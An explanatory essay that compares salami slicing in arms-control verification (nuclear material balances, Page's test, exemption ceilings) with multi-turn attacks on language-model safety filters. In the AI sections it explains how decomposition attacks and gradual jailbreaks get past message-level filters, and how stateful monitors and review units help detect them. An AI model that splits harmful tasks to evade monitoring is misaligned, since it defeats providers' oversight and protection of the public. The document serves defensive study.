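# Hazardous Tasks Split into Permitted Steps: Arms-Control Verification and the Testing of AI Safety Filters

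## What does it mean to split a prohibited task into permitted steps?

Salami slicing, a term from politics, means reaching a prohibited result through many steps, each too small or too ordinary to provoke a response. Arms-control inspectors have faced the practice for decades, because much of what a government needs for a forbidden weapon also has permitted uses. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face it too. A model that refuses a dangerous task may still help with every part of it if a user asks for the parts separately and combines the answers elsewhere.

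A harmless example shows the structure. Nora hates surprise parties and has asked the only shopkeeper in her village not to supply one for her. Her friend Ben wants to hold one anyway. If he orders "everything for Nora's surprise party", the shopkeeper will refuse. So he buys flour and sugar on Monday, candles on Wednesday and thirty paper cups on Friday. Other customers buy the same things every week, and no single purchase is objectionable, but together they give Ben what he needs to hold the party on Saturday.

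### From Hungarian politics to Schelling's threshold

The phrase "salami tactics" dates from at least the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, claimed to have beaten his rivals by inciting them to abandon ever larger pieces of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami", as Maass recounts in *Salami Tactics* (2021). The American strategist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War.

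In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet, then stands up, then wades, and no position differs enough from the last one to be worth a quarrel. Schelling explains that commitments are vague at the edges. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, so there is some threshold below which the commitment does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. An intruder who starts below the threshold and adds a little each time never produces the one event that would trigger the response. Small violations of a truce can grow this way for years. Schelling suggests that a country can make small intrusions riskier by reacting to one now and then, unpredictably.

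In most of these cases the victim sees the slice. Maass builds this into his definition, in which each move presents the rival with an accomplished fact, limited enough that reversing it would be worse for the rival than accepting it. The shopkeeper, however, would refuse Ben but does not know that there is anything to refuse. Ben's steps are too ordinary to notice, whereas the intruder in Schelling's example takes steps that are noticed but too small to punish. Both succeed because somebody compares each step, but never the total, with the threshold. A defender facing the intruder needs resolve, but the shopkeeper needs information, which verification is meant to supply.

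### What inspectors watch, and who decides

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. According to Ifft in *Witness for the Prosecution*, monitoring means gathering data about an obligation, and verification is the political judgement of whether a party is meeting it.

What inspectors monitor depends on what negotiators chose to count. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how past treaties between Washington and Moscow counted mainly missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. Under the system negotiated in the 1980s, the two sides exchanged data on every such item from its first entry in the accounts to its destruction. They checked a selection of the data with satellites, short-notice inspections and permanent posts at missile factories. The International Atomic Energy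 Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks governments' declarations in a similar way, and its accounting of nuclear material is designed to reveal many small losses by adding them up.

A declaration can be correct in every line and still omit an entire programme. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 made this clear to the IAEA, whose inspectors had mostly been checking declared material at declared sites. Mayhew and colleagues therefore treat correctness and completeness as separate goals, each requiring its own kind of access.

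An inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", Ifft explains, because judging something a violation may need evidence from beyond a single day's visit to one site. Governments make that judgment, in a joint commission under a two-party treaty or in an executive council or board under a treaty with more parties. This matters for salami slicing because the person who sees a single step is usually not the person who has to judge all the steps together.

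The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) listed "incremental violations" among the dangers that verification must guard against. Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), explains why rules attract them. He pictures a treaty as a core of clearly prohibited conduct with a grey zone around it. Governments tend to assume that a treaty allows whatever it does not prohibit, and Krass cites a similar principle of American contract law, that "anyone may get as close to the line as he can". If a rule judges each act separately, anyone who can divide a prohibited task into permitted steps can complete it without breaking the rule, because the rule does not cover the steps taken together.

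The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, which has not entered into force, is an unusually clear example because it prohibits only the explosion and none of the steps leading up to it. Ifft reports that the negotiators explicitly discussed preparations and left them legal, and that even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection.

This gap is harder to fix than a drafting mistake, because the alternatives are worse than they first appear. A rule about purposes would close it, but somebody would then have to establish purposes, which Ifft ranks as harder than collecting data or interpreting it. The shopkeeper would have to ask every customer what the candles are for. A rule against candles would be easy to apply, but it would leave the village without light in the next power cut. Krass points to a more workable course, which is to keep the rule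 about acts but consider more than the act itself. A large radar may belong to a banned missile defence or to a lawful system for tracking satellites, and intelligence about it can be interpreted only alongside everything else the state is doing.

### The layers around a language model

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) distinguish two layers of defence. The inner layer is the model's safety training, in which its developer teaches it to refuse certain requests. Pramod and colleagues call this layer brittle because people have found many ways around it. The outer layer is a monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic between user and model and can block it.

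The simplest monitor is a message filter, which judges only the current message. Such filters are often language models. Anthropic runs specially prompted or trained versions of its model Claude as classifiers, each of which checks for a particular kind of policy violation during the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that assesses each stretch of an answer in the context of the full conversation, so it can flag text that would look benign by itself. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. A pure message filter has no such record, so it can't detect a prohibited task that has been split into messages that each look permissible.

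Providers use several of these safeguards together. For its GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, OpenAI lists safety training, classifiers that check output as it is generated and can stop an answer midway, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic adds access controls, which limit who may use a capability at all, and offline monitoring, which happens afterward. Human investigators get involved late and rarely. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation, with more context and expertise, for a limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm.

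In the village, the shopkeeper's own scruples represent safety training, a clerk who reads each order at the till represents the message filter, and a bookkeeper who reviews the customers' tabs at night represents offline monitoring. Neither the shopkeeper nor the clerk objects to Ben's candles, so only the bookkeeper has a chance of noticing a problem.

### Decomposition attacks and gradual jailbreaks

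A jailbreak is an attempt to get prohibited help from a model, and a multi-turn jailbreak is one that runs over several messages. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks, describes a process in which the user advances one harmful objective from turn to turn and may adapt each request to the earlier replies. The category covers two quite different kinds of attempt.

In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look permissible and combines the answers. Pramod and colleagues put the core of this into symbols. Let $h$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests. Then

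$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". Together the requests achieve the goal, and none achieves it alone. The second condition is weaker than it looks. It does not make every $q_i$ innocent, since a request can fall well short of the goal and still be objectionable in its own right. A careless attacker leaves steps like that lying about for a filter to find. The hard case is Ben's, where every step is also something that honest customers want.

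In a gradual jailbreak, the user leads the model little by little to an answer it would have refused at the outset. Suppose Ben chats with the shopkeeper about cakes, then about birthdays, then about how Nora surely didn't mean it, until the shopkeeper ices "Surprise, Nora!" on a sponge cake and hands it over. A clerk who checked only the goods leaving the shop could have stopped that prohibited cake, even with no memory. When Ben decomposes the task, the prohibited cake doesn't exist until he ices it in his own kitchen.

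The distinction determines what a defender can look for. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes labeling a conversation separately for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material that actually appears. A successful gradual jailbreak gets both labels, though the content may look harmful only to a reader who knows what came before it. A decomposition attack can be completed without any harmful content. In that case a reviewer can look only for intent, and can detect it only by seeing enough of the pieces. Attackers can also combine the methods. Li and colleagues note that a task split across separate sessions may involve gradual escalation within each one.

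### Units of review

The unit of review is whatever a reviewer judges as one whole, and it determines how many of the pieces the reviewer sees. Four units matter here.

| Unit of review | In the shop | What the shopkeeper could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One item at the counter | Candles |
| Conversation | One visit, however many items | Candles, sugar and thirty cups in one basket |
| Account | Everything on Ben's tab | Three dull visits that add up to a birthday |
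| Group of accounts | The tabs of Ben and four friends | Five dull tabs that add up to a birthday |

Li and colleagues use a coarser scale of turn, session and cross-session. It is worth splitting their widest scope into accounts and groups of accounts because a provider has to do more to review a group. To review Ben's tab, the shopkeeper only has to keep it. To review the five tabs together, the shopkeeper must first work out that these five people, out of everyone in the village, belong together, and may get that wrong.

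A monitor that judges a larger unit, such as a whole conversation, can still give its verdict early. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of its detector that rescores the whole conversation so far after every turn and raises an alert as soon as the risk score reaches a set threshold. Pramod and colleagues likewise specify separately what input a monitor receives and how often it gives a score. The bookkeeper can read the whole tab each time Ben buys something, or only at the end of the month, after the party has taken place.

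### Recall, false positives and attack success

Suppose the shop keeps 1,000 tabs, ten of which belong to people secretly preparing a forbidden party. The bookkeeper flags 8 of those ten and 99 of the other 990.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. At these rates, the bookkeeper has 107 flagged tabs, but only about one in thirteen has a party behind it, because honest customers are so much more numerous.

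The false-positive rate and recall rise and fall together. A detector like the one Hu and colleagues describe assigns each case a probability and flags those at or above a threshold, so raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more real cases. A stricter bookkeeper might flag 10 honest tabs (about 1%) and 5 of the ten parties. A third of the flags would be right, but half the parties would go unnoticed. In describing how it tunes its classifiers, Anthropic says both errors should be avoided. A recall figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues set a ceiling on false positives first and compare recall under it, arguing that a provider can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

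Rates also depend on the unit of review. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one message in almost 10% of harmless ten-message conversations, since $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag far fewer of them, though both systems could be reported as having a 1% false-positive rate.

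Attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker, here Ben, completes. Of the ten forbidden parties, the bookkeeper misses two, and both take place. Suppose the bookkeeper flags another two only after the last purchase, too late to stop them, and stops the remaining six in time. Four of the ten parties go ahead, so the attack success rate is 40%, even though recall is 80%. An unflagged attempt can also fail, because the model may refuse a step or give an answer too poor to use.

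"Completes" also needs a definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, says that multi-turn tests should state whether success requires one harmful response or the completion of a harmful task. For a gradual jailbreak, the two success rates may be similar. For a decomposition attack, they can be as far apart as possible. Ben's success rate is zero if success means that the shop handed over something prohibited, even though Nora has had her party.

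## How does nuclear accounting detect many small diversions?

Inspectors can add up plutonium in kilograms, which has let them work out quite precisely how well anyone can detect a prohibited total made of small steps. Ben's purchases have no common unit for adding a candle to a bag of flour. It is much less clear than with plutonium that harm in a conversation has such a unit.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls a diversion abrupt if a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and protracted if it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kg for plutonium, but Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues for about one-eighth of that.

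Small diversions are hardest to detect at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and separates out the plutonium, so inspectors there have to measure liquid in tanks and pipes, as well as powder.

### The balance and its error

At regular intervals the operator of the plant takes stock and compares the result with the books:

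$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}$$

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be present, calculated as opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments, less the amount the operator finds. A plant that opens the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 640 kg, ships 600 kg and closes with 137 kg has a MUF of 3 kg.

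If every measurement were exact, 3 kg would be missing. In practice, MUF is rarely zero, even when nothing has been diverted, and it can be negative, as though the plant had gained plutonium. Samples vary, instruments drift, and some material sticks to the inside of the equipment or leaves with the waste.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of this error, a measure of its typical size. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the MUF of a plant that has lost no material lies within $s$ of zero about two-thirds of the time and exceeds $1.645s$ one time in twenty. An inspector who raises an alarm above $1.645s$ therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If somebody removes $0.95s$, the alarm goes off only if the error adds another $0.695s$ or more, which has a probability of about 24%. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be $3.29s$, which is $1.645s$ to reach the threshold plus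 another $1.645s$ to offset all but the 5% of errors that lower the MUF most.

A diverter can conceal a loss by falsifying the records, for example by overstating shipments. Inspectors guard against this by remeasuring some of the material themselves. The diverter can also leave the records alone and count on the loss to pass for measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Most of the statistical theory concerns this second method. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) explicitly assume that the operator's data are truthful.

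### Why the year's total beats twelve monthly tests

Avenhaus and Jaech found in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981) that taking inventory more often fails as a remedy for large errors when losses are protracted. The reasoning behind the remedy is that less material passes through the plant between inventories, so each balance should have a smaller error and a loss should be easier to detect.

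The argument treats inspection as a game. In the version in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982), the operator decides whether to divert material and how to spread a given amount over the year, while the inspector chooses a test. A missed diversion is worse for the inspector than a detected one, and a false alarm harms both sides. Nobody can quantify these harms, but Avenhaus shows that the analysis doesn't require it. Once the two sides agree on a false-alarm probability, the game reduces to the probability of detection, which the inspector tries to raise and the operator tries to lower.

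The inspector's best strategy is to add up the MUFs of all the periods and test only the sum. Each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, so the intermediate inventories cancel. The sum is simply the balance for the whole year, as if nobody had taken stock in between. Against the diverter's best strategy, the probability of detection is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} - z\right),$$

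where $M$ is the total loss and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the overall balance. The value of $z$ depends on the false-alarm probability and is 1.645 for 5%. $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $a$.

In a year of twelve monthly balances with independent errors of size $s$, somebody could remove $11.4s$ in equal parts of $0.95s$. The year's loss would be twelve times the monthly loss, but the year's error is only $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ times the monthly error, because independent errors partly offset one another. The threshold for the total is $1.645 \times 3.46s \approx 5.7s$. The loss would be twice that, so the test would detect it with 95% probability.

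An inspector who tests every month needs a stricter threshold, since any of the twelve tests could raise a false alarm. To hold the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, each test can have only a 0.43% chance of one, which requires a threshold of $2.63s$. A monthly loss of $0.95s$ is far below that, so each test has only a 4.65% chance of detecting it. The chance of at least one alarm over the year is $1 - 0.9535^{12}$, or about 44%. Testing the same measurements one at a time instead of together therefore raises the chance of missing the diversion from 5% to 56%.

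No other test can guarantee more than a 95% chance of detection here. If the diverter takes equal amounts each month, every month carries equal evidence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most sensitive test then weights every month equally, which amounts to testing the total. The diverter can thus hold any inspector to 95% by taking equal amounts. An inspector who tests the total gets 95% however the diverter spreads the loss, because the total stays the same, so neither side can gain by changing strategy alone.

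The result depends on the inspector not knowing how the diversion is spread over the year. An inspector who knew that the diverter would act in March could do better by concentrating on March. If the diverter takes all $11.4s$ in one month, the monthly tests are nearly certain to detect it, because the loss exceeds their threshold by almost nine standard deviations. The test on the total still has a 95% chance of detecting it, but only in December.

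Dividing a plant into smaller accounting areas has the same drawback as dividing a year into shorter accounting periods. According to *MUF and SigmaMUF*, Sandia Labs' documentation for a program that analyses material balances, smaller areas help to locate a loss but do not raise the probability of detecting one that a diverter spreads across several areas, and may lower it.

### Shared inventories and biased instruments

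In the example, monthly errors were independent of each other. Real balances are correlated, and some correlations help the inspector detect diversions while others make detection much harder.

Adjacent balances share an inventory, so an error in measuring it cancels out in the year's total. If the operator overestimates the stock at the end of March by 1 kg, March's MUF comes out 1 kg too low and April's 1 kg too high. Suppose each inventory has an error as large as the combined error of a month's receipts and shipments. The total then has a standard deviation of $2.16s$ instead of $3.46s$, and a loss of $7.1s$ has a 95% chance of being detected. Under these assumptions, the diverter's best pattern is now to take twice as much in the first and last months as in each of the others.

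Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, cause more trouble than random ones because they recur from one measurement to the next. Some do cancel. A scale that reads heavy at both the opening and the closing inventory hardly affects the difference between them if the stock is about the same. But a bias in measuring receipts can enter every monthly balance with the same sign, so over a year it grows twelvefold, compared with 3.46-fold for random error. If such a bias accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each monthly balance, the standard deviation of the year's total rises to $8.8s$, and the chance of detecting a loss of $11.4s$ falls from 95% to about 36%.

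Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, call systematic errors crucial to the effectiveness of accounting as a whole. These errors are also hard to estimate. An operator can learn the size of random errors by repeating a measurement, but repeating it on the same faulty scale does not reveal the fault, and some biases can be found only when several laboratories compare results.

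None of this removes the weakness of the monthly tests. The worst-case formula already accounts for correlations through $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. Sandia Labs also reports that later work that included systematic errors found that more frequent balances did not improve detection.

### The price of waiting

The year's total is known only at the end of the year, and by then material taken in January could be in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months if it started with plutonium in used fuel.

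Its timeliness goals, as Cochran quotes them, follow a similar scale:

| Material | Example | Detect an abrupt diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material | Plutonium in used fuel | Three months |
| Indirect-use material | Low-enriched uranium | One year |

The IAEA allowed longer periods in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared material or activity. Its 2022 glossary describes performance targets within an approach for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

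Cochran finds the one-month goal both too long and too short. A prepared state would need less than a month to make the parts, so detection could come too late. But a month is too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone could apply pressure.

Taking inventory more often speeds up detection, but only up to a point. In *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) proved that one test at the end of the year has a better chance of detecting diversion than a series of separate tests. They then calculated the expected detection time for a realistic plant and found that it first fell as they added inventories and then rose again. Shorter periods help because an alarm cannot come before a period ends, but each added inventory lowers the chance of any alarm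 at all. They suggested choosing the lowest acceptable probability of detection and then taking as many inventories as it allows.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

Safeguards statisticians borrowed a compromise from industrial quality control. In Page's test, the inspector keeps a running score $S$, which starts at zero, and updates it after every balance:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + x - k)$$

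Here $x$ is the latest MUF and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The inspector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit $h$.

Let $k = 0.5s$ and $h = 4s$. A month with a MUF of $0.3s$ leaves the score at zero, because that is below the allowance. If the next month's MUF is $1.4s$, the score rises to $0.9s$, and a MUF of $-0.2s$ the month after lowers it to $0.2s$. Small excesses therefore add up only if they continue. Because the score can never fall below zero, a long run of months with MUFs below the allowance cannot offset a later theft.

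The diverter who takes $0.95s$ a month adds an average of $0.45s$ to the score each month, so without measurement error the score would pass $4s$ in the ninth month. With error, the average time to an alarm is also about nine months, though it would sometimes take more than a year. A diverter who took all $11.4s$ at once would raise the score by about $10.9s$ and almost certainly set off the alarm that month.

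At an honest plant this test raises a false alarm about once in 336 months. An inspector can also run a mirror-image score for unexplained gains, as Beedgen (1987) does in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, which describes a computer program for such tests. Together, the two scores raise a false alarm about once in 168 months. Raising $h$ to $5s$ would reduce false alarms from the single score to about one in 930 months, but would delay the average alarm in the example from nine months to about eleven.

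| Test | $0.95s$ taken every month | $11.4s$ taken in one month | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on the year's total | 95% detected | 95% detected | End of the year |
| Twelve monthly tests | About 44% detected | Almost always detected | End of any month |
| Page's test | Alarm after about nine months on average | Almost always detected that month | End of any month |

The calculation again assumes independent errors, so with real data the inspector must first remove the correlations. The usual method is to predict each MUF from the earlier ones and test only the difference between the predicted and actual values. This works well if the inspector knows how large the errors are and how they are related. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, simulated many idealised plants and found that modest mistakes in the inspector's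 estimates of the errors did little harm across the whole group but could matter at a particular plant. In an extreme example, Beedgen simulated a plant where the input measurement had an error of 1% and ran the tests as if the error were 0.3%. The scores went far beyond their limits although nobody had taken any material.

Adding up MUFs can also fail to detect a late loss. Beedgen considers a test that compares the running total of all MUFs with a limit after each of 23 balances. If somebody takes 30 kg in the last period, the test has only about an 11% chance of detecting it, because the running total already contains 22 periods of accumulated error. A test of a different design detected the same loss in his simulation. Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available test at once, since each adds false alarms.

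### Miller's critique and the problem of scale

All of these results are in multiples of $s$, which is large at a large plant. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% error has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. One missing significant quantity is then a tenth of a standard deviation. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, a test on the year's total has about a 6% chance of detecting this loss, barely above the false-alarm rate. The loss would have to be 263 kg for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

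Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990) that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large reprocessing plants. For the one Japan was planning at Rokkasho, he assumed a 1% error and one inventory a year, and calculated that the smallest detectable loss would be 246 kg of plutonium, more than thirty significant quantities. Lyman (2005) revisits the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

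The IAEA knew about the gap, and for a time it judged operators' balances by an "accountancy verification goal" based on what instruments could achieve. It had dropped the term by 1991. Lyman remarks that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, while others could see it as a way of hiding how poor the capability was.

How damaging this is depends partly on whether the goals are requirements. Miller thought it reasonable to treat them as criteria that effective safeguards must meet. Cochran notes that the advisory group that drew them up in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and said they were not requirements. On that reading, an inspection regime that misses a goal has not necessarily failed, but a state could still remove a bomb's worth of plutonium with little risk that the annual balance would reveal it.

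Lyman suggests that inspectors tolerate more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. At the plant in the example, this would help very little. Accepting a false alarm in one year out of five would raise the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 6% to about 23%, but most of that increase would come from alarms that would sound even if nothing were missing.

### Better measurements and more frequent balances

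James Lovett, a former IAEA official, was more hopeful in *Physics and Society* (1990). He agreed that current safeguards for reprocessing were not effective, but he believed that they could be, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. The IAEA was still using a threshold of 250 kg for a large plant, based on estimates of measurement quality from the late 1960s. It had declined to update the figure because, it said, this would penalise operators for measuring well. Lovett thought an error of 0.3% was realistic, which would lower the threshold to 75 kg, still more than nine significant quantities. Fifteen years later, Lyman found that the IAEA's standard figure for measurement error at reprocessing plants was still 1%.

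Lovett placed more hope in near-real-time accounting, in which the operator draws up a balance every few days without stopping the plant. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks at any moment, where instruments can measure its volume and concentration, and the operator can estimate the rest. Forty or fifty balances a year give the inspector enough data for Page's test. Lovett cites an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that, even with a 1% error, such a system could give credible assurance at 18 kg for a one-week balance and 24 kg over a year.

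The one-week figure is easy to understand. If 8 tonnes pass through the plant in fifty weeks, one week's share is 160 kg, and 1% of that is 1.6 kg. Even with errors in measuring the tanks, a sudden loss of a few significant quantities would stand out. The figure of 24 kg for a whole year is more surprising. Avenhaus and Jaech proved that dividing the year does not by itself make a protracted loss easier to detect, so the improvement must come from something else.

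One possible source is an assumption that most of the error is random. If the fifty weekly errors of 1.6 kg were independent, they would add up to only about 11 kg over the year, compared with 80 kg if they all came from the same bias. The other possible source is the plant's own history. As Lovett describes it, Page's test in effect looks for a change in the slope of the cumulative MUF. A constant bias produces a constant slope, so an inspector who knows the plant's usual slope can discount it. But a diversion at a steady rate since the plant opened also produces a constant slope, and an inspector who used that record as the baseline would discount the diversion too.

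Miller had himself proposed more frequent accounting, and calculated that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But Lyman points out that a full inventory of a large plant, with the equipment cleaned out, takes about a week. Near-real-time accounting therefore relies on measuring material still in process, and its sensitivity depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

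*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) describes nuclear accounting at Thorp, a large reprocessing plant in England. Gauges measured the volume in the tanks every few seconds, but plutonium concentration was measured much less often. The operator drew up approximate balances roughly every day, inferring the concentration from the density of the liquid, and complete balances less than once a week.

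### Process monitoring, seals and cameras

Operators also collect many data other than plutonium measurements, such as the levels, temperatures and densities in their tanks. Burr and colleagues propose comparing each reading with the prediction of a model of the plant, and testing the differences together with the MUFs. Small changes are especially easy to detect in a tank that is supposed to be idle, because two readings from the same gauge share the same bias, which cancels when the inspector subtracts one from the other.

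This is consistent with Avenhaus and Jaech, because it adds new measurements rather than dividing up the old ones. It also uses knowledge of how a diversion might happen. Burr and colleagues therefore claim a high probability of detecting any type of abrupt loss, but only those protracted losses that follow routes the analyst has specified. They mention two further obstacles: international inspectors did not yet have an accepted way to authenticate the data, which come from the operator's own equipment, and no one was yet using process monitoring quantitatively to meet detection goals.

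Containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras, avoid the statistical problem by detecting access to the material. A broken seal is as visible on a store of 8 tonnes as on one of 8 kg, so this protection does not weaken as the plant grows. But it covers only the routes that are sealed or filmed, and the IAEA lists tampering with these devices among the ways of concealing a diversion. It also does not measure how much material is missing, so inspectors use it to supplement accounting.

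### What happened at real plants

A leak at Thorp showed how slowly accounting can detect a large loss, even when nobody is trying to hide it. A feed pipe to a measuring tank broke, and solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, leaked out. Lyman reports that the first warning came from the plant's accounts, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. But it came in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff took another month to confirm it. In 2001 the plant's owner and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as fully operational. After the leak, the owner said that the accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material promptly.

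After an alarm, inspectors investigate before they accuse anyone, since an ambiguity is not yet a violation. Avenhaus and colleagues noted in 1985 that there was no generally accepted procedure for such an investigation. At a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, powder began sticking to the equipment soon after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had built a device to measure the stuck material in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore could not rule out a diversion even if nearly all of the plutonium was still in the building. It asked the operator to open the equipment and recover the powder, and the operator resisted until the discrepancy became public. The operator then replaced and cleaned out the equipment, at a cost Lyman puts at $100 million, and announced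 in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

Both cases fit the statistics. The accounts revealed that something was wrong, but slowly, and only once the discrepancy had grown to many significant quantities. The cases provide little evidence about deliberate protracted diversion, because a careful diverter would stop well before the total became conspicuous.

Inspectors now combine several of these methods. The IAEA lists evaluating material balances as one way to detect protracted diversion, and inspecting in the middle of an accounting period as one way to detect abrupt diversion. Burr and colleagues describe large reprocessing plants that close a balance every 10 to 30 days and treat a MUF of more than two or three standard deviations as an alarm. They recommend keeping a yearly decision as well, partly because many plants shut down and clean out their equipment once a year, which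 puts most of the material into a form that is easy to measure.

Rokkasho, the plant Miller used as his example, received the most elaborate safeguards system of all, developed over more than a decade of international work. Lyman, writing while the plant was still in start-up testing, had seen no report claiming that the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The system's designers attributed their success above all to open cooperation between the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator. A state intent on diversion would have little reason to cooperate in this way. It could also process material at an undeclared site, where inspectors would have no material balance to test.

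## How do treaties deal with pieces spread over sites, suppliers and exemptions?

A material balance covers one plant, or part of one. A state could also collect what it needs in small amounts from many laboratories, warehouses and foreign sellers, each too minor to interest an inspector. Treaties have to exempt small holdings, or inspectors would spend their time on things like a gram of plutonium in a measuring instrument. But exempted amounts add up, so several agreements limit the total as well as the individual amounts.

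### Ceilings on small amounts

States without nuclear weapons accept inspection under agreements modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. A state's exempted plutonium and enriched uranium, wherever they are, may never exceed 1 kg combined. Less sensitive materials have their own ceilings, such as 10 tonnes for natural and slightly depleted uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium.

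A kilogram of reactor fuel is far less useful to a bomb-maker than a kilogram of plutonium, so the 1 kg ceiling applies to a weighted sum. Plutonium counts in full. For uranium of mass $m$ and enrichment $e$, the fraction that is the fissile isotope uranium-235, the rule is

$$\text{counted mass} = \begin{cases} e\,m & \text{if } e \ge 0.2 \\ 5e^2\,m & \text{if } e < 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Both lines give the same answer at 20%, so a state gains nothing by stopping just short of that level.

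Suppose a state has exempted 300 g of plutonium at one institute, 500 g of uranium enriched to 90% at another, and 25 kg of uranium enriched to 4% at a third. These count as 300 g, 450 g and 200 g, or 950 g in all. The state cannot also exempt 100 g of plutonium at a fourth institute, even though this is the smallest holding by this measure, because it would take the total over the limit.

A state can exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium, one-eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. If Cochran is right that the significant quantity should be about 1 kg, that is enough for a bomb. The IAEA would at least know, because the state has to request the exemption. A separate exemption, for gram quantities in instrument sensors, has no limit on the total.

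The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets two limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, a group that includes nerve agents and has few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of them at any time for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. Each limit prevents something the other would allow. Under the yearly limit alone, a state that acquired 0.9 tonnes a year and used none would have 9 tonnes after ten years. If only stocks were limited, it could repeatedly use up a tonne and make another, and so keep a much larger production line working.

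Within the national total, the annex also limits each place of production:

| Place of production | Permitted purpose | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four purposes | The national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Further approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

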